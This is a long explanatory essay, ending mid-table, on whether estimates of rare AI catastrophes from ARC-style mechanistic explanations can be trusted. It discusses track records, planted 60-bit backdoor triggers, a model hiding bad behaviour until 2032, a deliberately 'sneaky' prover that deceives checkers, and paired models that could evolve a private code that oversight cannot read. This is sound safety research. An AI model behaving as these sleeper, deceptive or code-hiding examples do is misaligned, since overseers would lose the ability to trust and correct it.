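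### Wide random networks

The best results are for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Wu and colleagues gave these networks random weights and tried to estimate their average output on random inputs without running them.

They used cumulant propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time. The inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Simple algebra gives their exact averages and correlations after they are multiplied by a layer's weights. The ReLU function is harder, so the basic method treats each number entering it as if it followed a bell curve with the right average and variance, a case with known formulas. For example, a standard bell curve has an average of about 0.40 after a ReLU. The results then go into the next layer, and so on until the output.

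The numbers inside a real network don't quite follow bell curves, so the method can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from one. Tracking more of them takes more computing but usually gives a better estimate. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a strict enough accuracy target, a version of the method needs about n times less computing than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while most of their experiments used ReLU.

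The tests covered networks 4 to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The true answers came from running the networks on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256, with the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest setting of K. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse.

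They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a check for whether a number exceeded 3, which made the average output a probability. Using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of about 2 in a million with a typical error of under 30%. That many runs would miss such an event 99% of the time. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about 2 in 100 million.

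This is good evidence that an estimator can be right about events it has almost no chance of sampling. But somebody had to sample those events to find out that it was right. In 17 billion runs, an event with a probability of 2 in 100 million should happen about 300 times. Seeing even a few cases of an event with a probability of 10^-18 would take hundreds of millions of times as many runs.

Another experiment suggests that the record may not carry over to trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using the estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes a network less random.

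### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, invited the public to do better. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and estimate their average outputs with limited computing. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would use no sampling.

In Phase 1, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, much deeper than any in the paper. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), entries could use only about one 15,000th of the computing used to sample the reference answers. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box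 Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one strong entry, which runs every network on the same evenly spread set of inputs. On the public networks, it scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling.

This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since nobody knows what the best possible algorithm is. Still, the method that clearly beat sampling at 2 and 4 hidden layers had no such advantage at 32. For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. This is reasonable if the aim is to develop those methods. But the organisers chose the second set of networks after seeing the results from the first, which matters if the results are to be used as a track record.

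The contest also showed how a record can mislead. *predicting a network without running*, an account of Phase 1 by jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd out of 311, reports that two teams made the formula's answers three times better by multiplying them by about 0.992, and that nobody can explain why this works. The constant has an excellent record on networks of that size, but nobody has any reason to expect it to work at another width or depth. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* list fine-tuned constants among the things that make a method less interesting.

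AIcrowd graded each Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. Some entrants submitted hundreds of times to learn more about the public 50, which turned out to be unusually easy. jamesrahenry puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 500. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones. If it was recognising the public networks, its public score would be weak evidence of how it performed on any others. The organisers also removed two entries from the top of the leaderboard because their scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could explain.

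All this happened in a small contest about averages, with only prize money at stake. AIcrowd has a good remedy, which is to decide the final ranking by running each team's chosen entry on networks nobody has seen. A developer who wanted to rely on an estimator's record would also need to test it on unseen networks, and those would have to be trained networks.

### An earlier test on language models

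The one substantial test on trained language models is older, and its results were worse for ARC. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model predicted a particular word or word fragment next. For each of eight kinds of random input, they picked 256 of these words or fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

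ARC's ideas inspired one of the methods, which splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part of any run with the second part of any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion imaginary ones. The rival methods search for inputs that produce the target, then correct for the bias the search introduces. If the search makes an input a million times more likely, each success with that input counts as a millionth of a success.

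ARC's method beat naive sampling but lost to both search methods. Jacob Hilton later said in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that black-box methods, which don't analyse a model's internals, were ahead at the time. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, likes the study but writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that it is ultimately a negative result for ARC's methods. He is right, although the losing method analyses only the last step of the network and is much cruder than what ARC hopes to build.

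Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of input, froze them, and then tested them on the other four. The results were much the same, which strengthens the track record. But Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. This was a fair way to compare methods, some of which often returned zero. A developer facing an event that nobody can sample would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to, and would have to hope that a correction fitted to more common events still worked.

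ARC might not even accept the measured frequency as the right answer. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts, multiplying the frequencies gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12. This assumes the properties are independent, but untrue prompts may also tend to be unkind. That correlation would come from the people who write prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the network might not reveal it.

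According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that the estimator needs to account for such a correlation only if the model itself "knows" about it. By that standard, an estimate could be far from the measured frequency without being a failure. Matolcsi finds the position reasonable but says that after a year at ARC he still can't explain part of what it means. Until someone can, nobody can use the standard to judge whether an estimate is right.

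### The assumption that ARC bans

Michael Winer's account of research at the Alignment Research Center lists four things that a mechanistic method must never assume:

- A model whose loss (its score for mistakes) was low on 100 random inputs has a low average loss.
- Two neurons whose activity was correlated on 100 inputs are correlated in general.
- The same is true if the 100 samples come from a calculated description of an earlier layer, instead of from real inputs.
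- If somebody builds a "ridiculously complicated object" out of the model and tries it on 100 samples, its average on those samples is its true average.

Trusting a track record requires a very similar assumption, that an estimator whose errors were small on 100 networks will have small errors on the next one. An estimator that uses an explanation containing a trillion numbers is also an extremely complicated object. So ARC would remove the assumption from the calculation, but a developer who relied on the track record would bring it back when deciding whether to believe the result.

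Strictly speaking, this is consistent, because Winer's rule covers only the estimator's assumptions about a network, not people's assumptions about the estimator. People also can't entirely avoid relying on past performance, since they trust even the computer that runs a proof checker partly because it has worked before.

The rule exists because training selects networks for looking good, and that reason is a better guide than the rule itself to when a record of correct answers has value as evidence. By that reasoning, a record is good evidence if nothing has selected the estimator, the explanation or the test networks for looking good on the test.

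Cumulant propagation on random networks meets this standard fairly well. The method uses no machine-found explanation, and the networks' weights are random. Wu and colleagues also have a theory of how the errors should behave, and they tested it by removing two adjustments that, according to the theory, the method needs. The error then stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, as predicted. Their reason to expect good results on a network 10,000 units wide is therefore mostly the theory, which the tests check.

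A machine-found explanation of a trained network would have much weaker support. Training has selected the network, and a search has selected the explanation. If developers also train against the estimate, they will favour networks on which it is too low. No theory yet predicts how large the errors should be here. People would have only the record of correct answers, and they would be using it in the way Winer's rule forbids an estimator to use a network's behaviour.

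### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a small doubt about the explanation can matter more than the estimate itself. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when an argument gives a tiny probability for a disaster, the argument may be wrong, and the disaster may then be much more likely. The overall probability has to include both possibilities:

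P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(disaster if it is wrong) × P(wrong).

In the three-condition example, the explanation gives a catastrophe probability of 10^-18. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the independence claim is false and that the three conditions in fact always occur together. The probability in that case is 10^-6, so the overall probability is

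0.999 × 10^-18 + 0.001 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-9.

This total is a billion times higher than the estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If a better explanation lowered the estimate from 10^-18 to 10^-30, the total would still be about 10^-9.

The one-in-a-billion chance of failure is an average over two possibilities. The developer is 99.9% sure that the network practically never fails, and otherwise thinks it fails once in a million inputs. If the network receives a billion inputs a day, it will either cause no catastrophes for millions of years or cause about a thousand on the first day.

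An error this extreme is one that sampling would catch. Ten million test runs would almost certainly include a catastrophe if the true rate were one in a million. Smaller errors are more of a problem. Suppose the developer runs the network a billion times without seeing a catastrophe, and still thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the explanation is wrong. If the true rate is well above one in a billion, the clean runs would be very unlikely. If it is well below, the error adds little to the risk. The worst case is a rate of about one in a billion, which has a 37% chance of producing a billion clean runs. The overall probability is then at most about

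0.001 × 0.37 × 10^-9 ≈ 4 × 10^-13.

So a developer who combines sampling with an imperfect explanation can support a much lower figure than either could alone. That figure is still about 400,000 times higher than 10^-18. The calculation also assumes that inputs after release come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

### How many tests it would take

A track record is an obvious source for the 1 in 1,000 chance. Statisticians use the "rule of three": if N independent tests produce no failures, you can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N, because a failure rate of 3/N has only about a 5% chance of producing N successes in a row. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000, you would need about 3,000 tests without a large error.

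The same rule shows how quickly the requirement grows. In this table, a false independence claim always means that the true probability is 10^-6:

| Chance that the claim is false | Overall probability of catastrophe | Tests needed without a large error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-9 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10^-12 | 3 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 × 10^-18 | 3 trillion |

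The explanation may well be more reliable than the second row suggests, but 3,000 clean tests couldn't show it. Bringing the overall probability close to the estimator's 10^-18 would take the 3 trillion clean tests in the last row, and nobody is going to run that many.

Wu and colleagues used 205 random networks in their experiment on rare events. They published only average errors, which don't show whether the method was badly wrong about any one network. If it was never badly wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1.5%. They could test more, because random networks take almost no effort to make. According to jamesrahenry, one entrant published 500,000 random networks with their average outputs during the contest.

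But the tests have to be on networks like the one in question, and no company has 3,000 frontier models to test. A company would have to use much smaller trained networks and assume that the failure rate stays the same as networks grow. ARC itself says that good estimates are hard to produce even for tiny trained networks. The tests also have to be independent, so 3,000 networks from nearly identical training runs don't count as 3,000 tests. If the explainer misses something in one of them, it may well miss the same thing in the rest.

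ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, lists surprise accounting as a way to judge a mechanistic estimate, in addition to comparing it with the model's actual accuracy. But surprise accounting can favour an explanation that leaves out a rare interaction, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about rare events.

### Asking many questions about one network

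A developer could avoid the problem of finding similar networks by testing the estimator on many questions about the network they plan to release. In Wu and Hilton's study, 256 targets for each of eight kinds of input gave 2,048 questions about each model, all with measurable answers.

Those questions are not worth 2,048 independent tests, because one mistake in an explanation can affect many answers. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard formula gives the number of independent tests they are worth as

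2,048 / (1 + 2,047 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

All the questions also have to be about events common enough to sample. A developer could test events with probabilities of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion, and see whether the errors grow as the events get rarer. If they grow quickly, the developer knows not to trust estimates for even rarer events. If they don't, that is encouraging, but one in a billion is still nine orders of magnitude away from 10^-18. In the experiment on random networks, the method's advantage over the alternatives disappeared only when events became rare enough, so a few good results on more common events wouldn't have revealed where the advantage ended.

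### Using triggers that somebody has found

People can sometimes show that an estimate is too low without knowing the true answer or finding a catastrophic input by random sampling. Suppose the estimator returns 10^-18 and a search then finds a group of inputs that cause a catastrophe. If those inputs together have a probability of 10^-12 under the distribution D, the true probability is at least 10^-12, and the estimate is at least a million times too low.

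A developer could hire several teams to look for triggers and record how often they prove the estimator wrong. This test is valuable because it catches the dangerous kind of error. It also works on the actual network, however rare the triggers are.

The record would be least informative about the cases ARC wants its method for. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it becomes convinced the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but an intelligent model might notice other details that didn't fit. If the testers find nothing, either the estimate is right or the trigger is too hard to find. If a search could reliably distinguish the two, the developer would hardly need the estimate.

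### Planting rare behaviours

Developers could also create the rare event, so that they would know roughly how likely it was. For instance, they could train a network to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular code of 60 random bits. If those bits are random in inputs drawn from D, the code appears with a probability of 2^-60, or about 10^-18. This is the easiest way to get a known answer for an event that rare. Developers could insert the code into a few thousand ordinary inputs to confirm that it triggers the misbehavior, and then check whether the estimator's answer was close to the right number.

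The answer is only a lower limit, since the network might have other triggers that nobody planted, or respond to codes that are nearly right. If it also misbehaves when exactly one of the 60 bits is wrong, 61 codes work instead of one, and the true probability is 61 times higher. The developers could check for this by running the network on those codes, but they can't check for triggers they haven't thought of.

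Planted behaviours may also be easier to explain than natural ones. An explainer that follows the training run would see every example that taught the network the code, all pushing the weights towards the same simple rule. A behaviour that emerged from billions of ordinary examples might leave no obvious trace. An independent team could make the test harder by planting behaviours through training data that never shows the trigger directly, and by not telling the people running the explainer how many there are or what they do. An estimator that passed thousands of these tests would deserve a good deal of trust about planted behaviours, and somewhat less about behaviours that nobody intended.

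## Can AI systems write the explanations and check them for us?

A developer could ask an AI system to read the explanation, rather than only testing the estimator's answers. A computer can process a trillion numbers in hours. AI systems could also write the explanations. They already do both for the short English explanations that most interpretability researchers use, with mixed results.

### Explaining one neuron at a time

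In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to have GPT-4 explain every neuron in an older language model, GPT-2. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each word the model reads. The method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
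2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and guessed the activation on each word.
3. A program compared the guesses with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the description's score.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text, because it captured only a correlation.

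*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put these descriptions through two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron responded to all the text that fit its description and to no other text. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether it carried the concept the description named. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

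Later work mostly explains "features" instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder finds them by rewriting a network's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is a feature. Researchers test descriptions of features in the same two ways. In *SAEExplainer*'s (2026) version of the first test, a language model reads the description and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the second test, researchers force the feature to a high value while the network writes, and a judge model has to pick out the resulting text using only the description.

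### Describing larger parts of a network

A network's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models to translate these lists into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model turns the list into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the list from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the rebuilt lists eventually accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the real ones.

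Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

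The team also tested a description by editing it. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference between them to the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions contain false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text, so the team reads them mainly for repeated themes.

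AI-written descriptions of a model's internal states do contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could identify facts about a document, such as the native language of the person who wrote an English essay. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own internal states than when it read the document.

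*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states its objection in its title. A description can be specific enough to identify one internal state without explaining what the network does with it, much as a number plate identifies a car without explaining how the engine works.

AI agents can also run experiments on a network and explain its circuits, the groups of parts that carry out a particular task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part it studied, and GPT-5 then tried to match its explanations to the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the human experts, but it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

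This turned out to be a poor test. Claude seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one part of a network a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word before the current one, but in a wider test it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues suggest testing whether parts with the same description can replace each other in the network, which requires no human answer.

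These circuits are also small. The largest of the six has 64 parts. A newer benchmark, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), has 84 circuits that average fewer than two parts each.

### High scores for poor explanations

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, gives worse explanations than a trained one. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models, and had another language model write and score the explanations.

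They used a score called fuzzing, in which the scoring model reads a description and a text with certain words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the description. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, the team kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the network had no consistent input for any word. Scores in this control were near chance.

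The random networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few, and a description of such a feature can be accurate. But it describes only the input text and nothing the network learned to do with it. A developer who looked only at the average score could wrongly believe they had learned something about the network's reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this sort of false confidence among the risks of interpretability for safety.

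A high score doesn't require reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of features. Most of the positive examples were 17-word snippets with the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

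The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The rule's score falls to 0.880 under a different assumption about where some of them were. The language models also don't seem to have used the shortcut much, although only 16 items per model could show this. The tests are still bad, because a high score on them wouldn't be evidence that the description was good.

Chen then built a fairer test by cutting the text at random places. A commercial scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the real descriptions, and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. So the descriptions did help, but they were far from a full account of a feature.

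A description can also be true but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found over 100 features that shared the description "plural nouns". Such a description could predict each feature well without showing how it differs from the others. A search that keeps whatever scores best will tend to favour descriptions like this.

### Many explanations of one network

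More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only six neurons between its inputs and its output, so they could test every possible circuit inside it.

Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with every activation. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total, and most of these were incompatible with each other.

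They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found both, matching them to the network in 159 different ways. An explanation counted only if changing its parts always had the same effect as changing the matching parts of the network. So passing an intervention test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one either.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. Going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. The problem might be smaller in large networks than in these toy ones, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects this should have to show why. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same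 Data Learn Different Features* (2025) studied larger networks and found that some high-scoring features appeared in only one of several training runs.

How much it matters that many explanations can fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. It is a serious problem for people who want to know the one algorithm a network uses. ARC only needs a good estimate, so having many explanations would do no harm if they all gave the same estimate. They do for XOR, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every explanation agrees on all of them.

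For rare outputs, however, two explanations can both match everything anyone has observed and still lead to very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe, as in the three-condition example. A developer could therefore run the search several times and compare the estimates. If they differ by a factor of a billion, at least one explanation is badly wrong, and the developer can tell this without reading any of them.

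### What carries over to formal explanations

Some of these faults come from writing explanations in English. The phrase "plural nouns" is vague and a made-up king is false, whereas a formal explanation has an exact meaning for the estimator that uses it. If nobody had explained the network before, an AI author also couldn't pass a check by recalling a published answer.

Two of the control tests would work just as well on formal explanations. A developer could give the estimator an explanation of a different network, as Chen did with shuffled descriptions. If the estimates stay equally accurate, the real explanation contributed nothing. A developer could also run the whole process on a network with random weights and check whether the explanations still score highly. Neither test would detect that an explanation omits a rare interaction, because omitting it would hardly change any score.

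People might even be able to compare structures that nobody has written down. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then checks whether the internal states of one network's variants are any more similar to each other than to those of the other network's variants.

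They tried this on 600 networks built to use six known methods of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting. A developer might use something similar to check whether a new network still works like an older, better-tested one. But the comparison could miss a new, rare behaviour if it took up very little of the network's internal activity.

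### Debate

If AI systems check explanations as well as write them, somebody has to decide whether to believe their reviews. A person who can't judge an explanation usually can't judge a review of it either. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way around this called debate. One AI system answers a question, and an equally capable one looks for a flaw in the answer. They break the disputed claim into smaller ones, argue about one of those, and continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. That judgement decides which system wins, and training rewards the winner.

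*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

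This gives a weak judge a chance of learning the truth from much stronger systems, as long as those systems are really opposed to each other. The honest side has to find only one real flaw, and the argument narrows quickly. Halving a calculation with a trillion steps 40 times leaves a single step, and the judge has to be right only about that step.

If every step were a fixed calculation, though, a program could judge each one as well as a person, and might be able to check all trillion steps without any debate. Debate is more useful when the last step requires human judgement, such as deciding whether an output counts as a catastrophe.

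Most debate experiments have used language models as both judge and debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these experiments show "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions. Researchers could score the judge against the known answers to those questions, but they could not do this for an explanation that no one understands.

### Flaws that neither side can find

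Debate fails if the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

The standard example uses a number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but his opponent can only guess which one to challenge. If she guesses wrong, he defends a true claim and wins.

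The same thing could happen with a machine-found explanation. Suppose the explanation contains a billion claims, each stating that two parts of a network are independent, and a search then finds inputs that make the catastrophe far more likely than estimated. Both debaters would know that something in the explanation is wrong, but they might both be unable to work out which claim is false.

One earlier solution requires the first debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. This solves the problem, but it loses most of the benefit of debate when the explanation contains a trillion numbers.

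### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the second debater admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. They call the first debater Alice and the second Bob:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these show that his earlier probability was off in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
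4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob can say that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities is far off. She will probably pick a range with no factor, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, he will be off by about 0.01. Her reward is therefore tiny, even though Bob never finds the factor.

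Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own on average against any dishonest Alice with not too much more computing than she uses. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, and that when training settles into an equilibrium, she answers almost all questions correctly. This second set of results depends on several assumptions:

- Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up.
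- The person must judge the final claims correctly.
- The argument must be "stable", so that small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.

To define stability, let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim has a different answer from the one given. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then the claim "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4, because each favourable study would need a 25% chance of error before the majority could be certain to disappear. An argument that needs all of 1,000 subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each could be enough to make it fail.

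If Alice can't find a stable argument, the method cautiously rejects her claim even if it is true. That is sensible, but it could make the method useless for very rare catastrophes. An explanation that supports a probability of 10^-18 may need all of a billion independence claims to hold, since one missed interaction could raise the probability a billionfold. Bob could then defeat a good explanation by giving each claim a tiny probability of being false.

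The theorem's upper limit on Bob's computing is also very high. An honest Alice can count on an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the final round. The limit on Bob's computing grows with the square of the precision he needs, which in this case multiplies it by about 18 trillion. If Alice names 20 subclaims each time, the limit grows by another factor of 2^60, or about 10^18. Bob might need far less computing in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

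An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake.

### Training for answers that people can check

Another approach is to train an AI system to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a larger "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that it would accept. They repeated this for several rounds, so the verifier had to keep learning to detect the sneaky prover's new incorrect solutions.

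During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the system on human judgements. But they got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a prover that is good at deceiving people, so a developer has to be sure which prover they are using.

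Training for clarity can also make answers less accurate, which researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving system unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The solutions became clearer without becoming less accurate, but the paper leaves tests with human readers to future work.

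Such a translator would appeal to ARC because the search for explanations could then ignore readability. But it can only help if a clear version of the explanation exists. If the structure of a large network is as complicated as ARC expects, a faithful translation could be as hard to follow as the original, and a clear one would have to leave things out.

### Who checks the checker?

An AI reviewer is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. A second AI system could review the first, but we would need a reason to trust the second, and so on.

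Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of flaws, ten reviewers would all miss a given flaw only once in 10 billion times. But if 1% of flaws fall into a blind spot they all share, they will all miss at least that 1%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot won't help. Systems that learned from similar data by similar methods could easily share blind spots.

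Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are especially prone to this problem, because the model that writes the descriptions and the model that reads them start as copies of the network they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the main training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the internal state's content. The two models could in principle develop a private code and still score well. The team discourages this by first training them on ordinary summaries and then penalising them for drifting too far.

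A developer can stop the regress when the AI system produces something that a simple program can test. In that case it doesn't matter whether the system is honest, or even whether anyone understands it:

| What the AI system produces | How to test it | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof about the network | Run a proof checker | The checker and the formal statement |
| An input that causes a catastrophe | Run the network on it | The catastrophe detector |
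| A false calculation in the explanation | Repeat that calculation | The program that repeats it |
| A report that the explanation has no flaws | No simple test | The AI system |
| An estimate of 10^-18 | No simple test | The explanation and the estimator |

The AI outputs that are easy to test are mostly evidence of problems with the network or its explanation. AI reviewers can therefore be very useful for rejecting explanations, even if people don't trust them. To accept an explanation, a developer usually needs to know that the reviewers would have found a flaw if there had been one. The main exception is a proof, but ARC doubts that tight proofs are possible for large networks.

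Debate rewards a reviewer for finding flaws, which is meant to make its silence more informative. This works only if people can recognise a flaw when a reviewer points it out. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists about methods for monitoring and controlling AI systems typically expect them to fail once people can no longer recognise flaws, even with untrusted advice. He says that nobody knows when that will happen and that many methods could fail at about the same time. People might then be unable to tell an AI assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

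He also worries about time. If current safety methods fail, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones, with much of their attention going to immediate threats. AI systems may propose solutions, but people may struggle to understand solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to rely on them. He thinks AI systems' conceptual research may also remain "slop", optimised to look good in the short term.

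This is a particular problem for ARC's plan, since much of the work it still needs is conceptual. A proof checker could test an AI system's proof of a theorem about an estimator in hours, but no program could test whether a proposed definition of "mechanistic" captured what people need, so researchers would have to work through it themselves. ARC is already looking for someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, so it may soon have many more proposals of this kind than its researchers have time to judge.

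## What would people still have to understand?

Suppose programs and AI systems did all the work on the explanation, so that no person ever had to open it. A developer who receives an estimate of 10^-18 would still need to know what the number refers to and what sort of program produced it. That leaves four things to understand:

| What people need to understand | How large it is | Can a person read it? | What happens if it is wrong |
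|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator's code | Perhaps a few thousand lines | Probably | Estimates may be wrong for every network |
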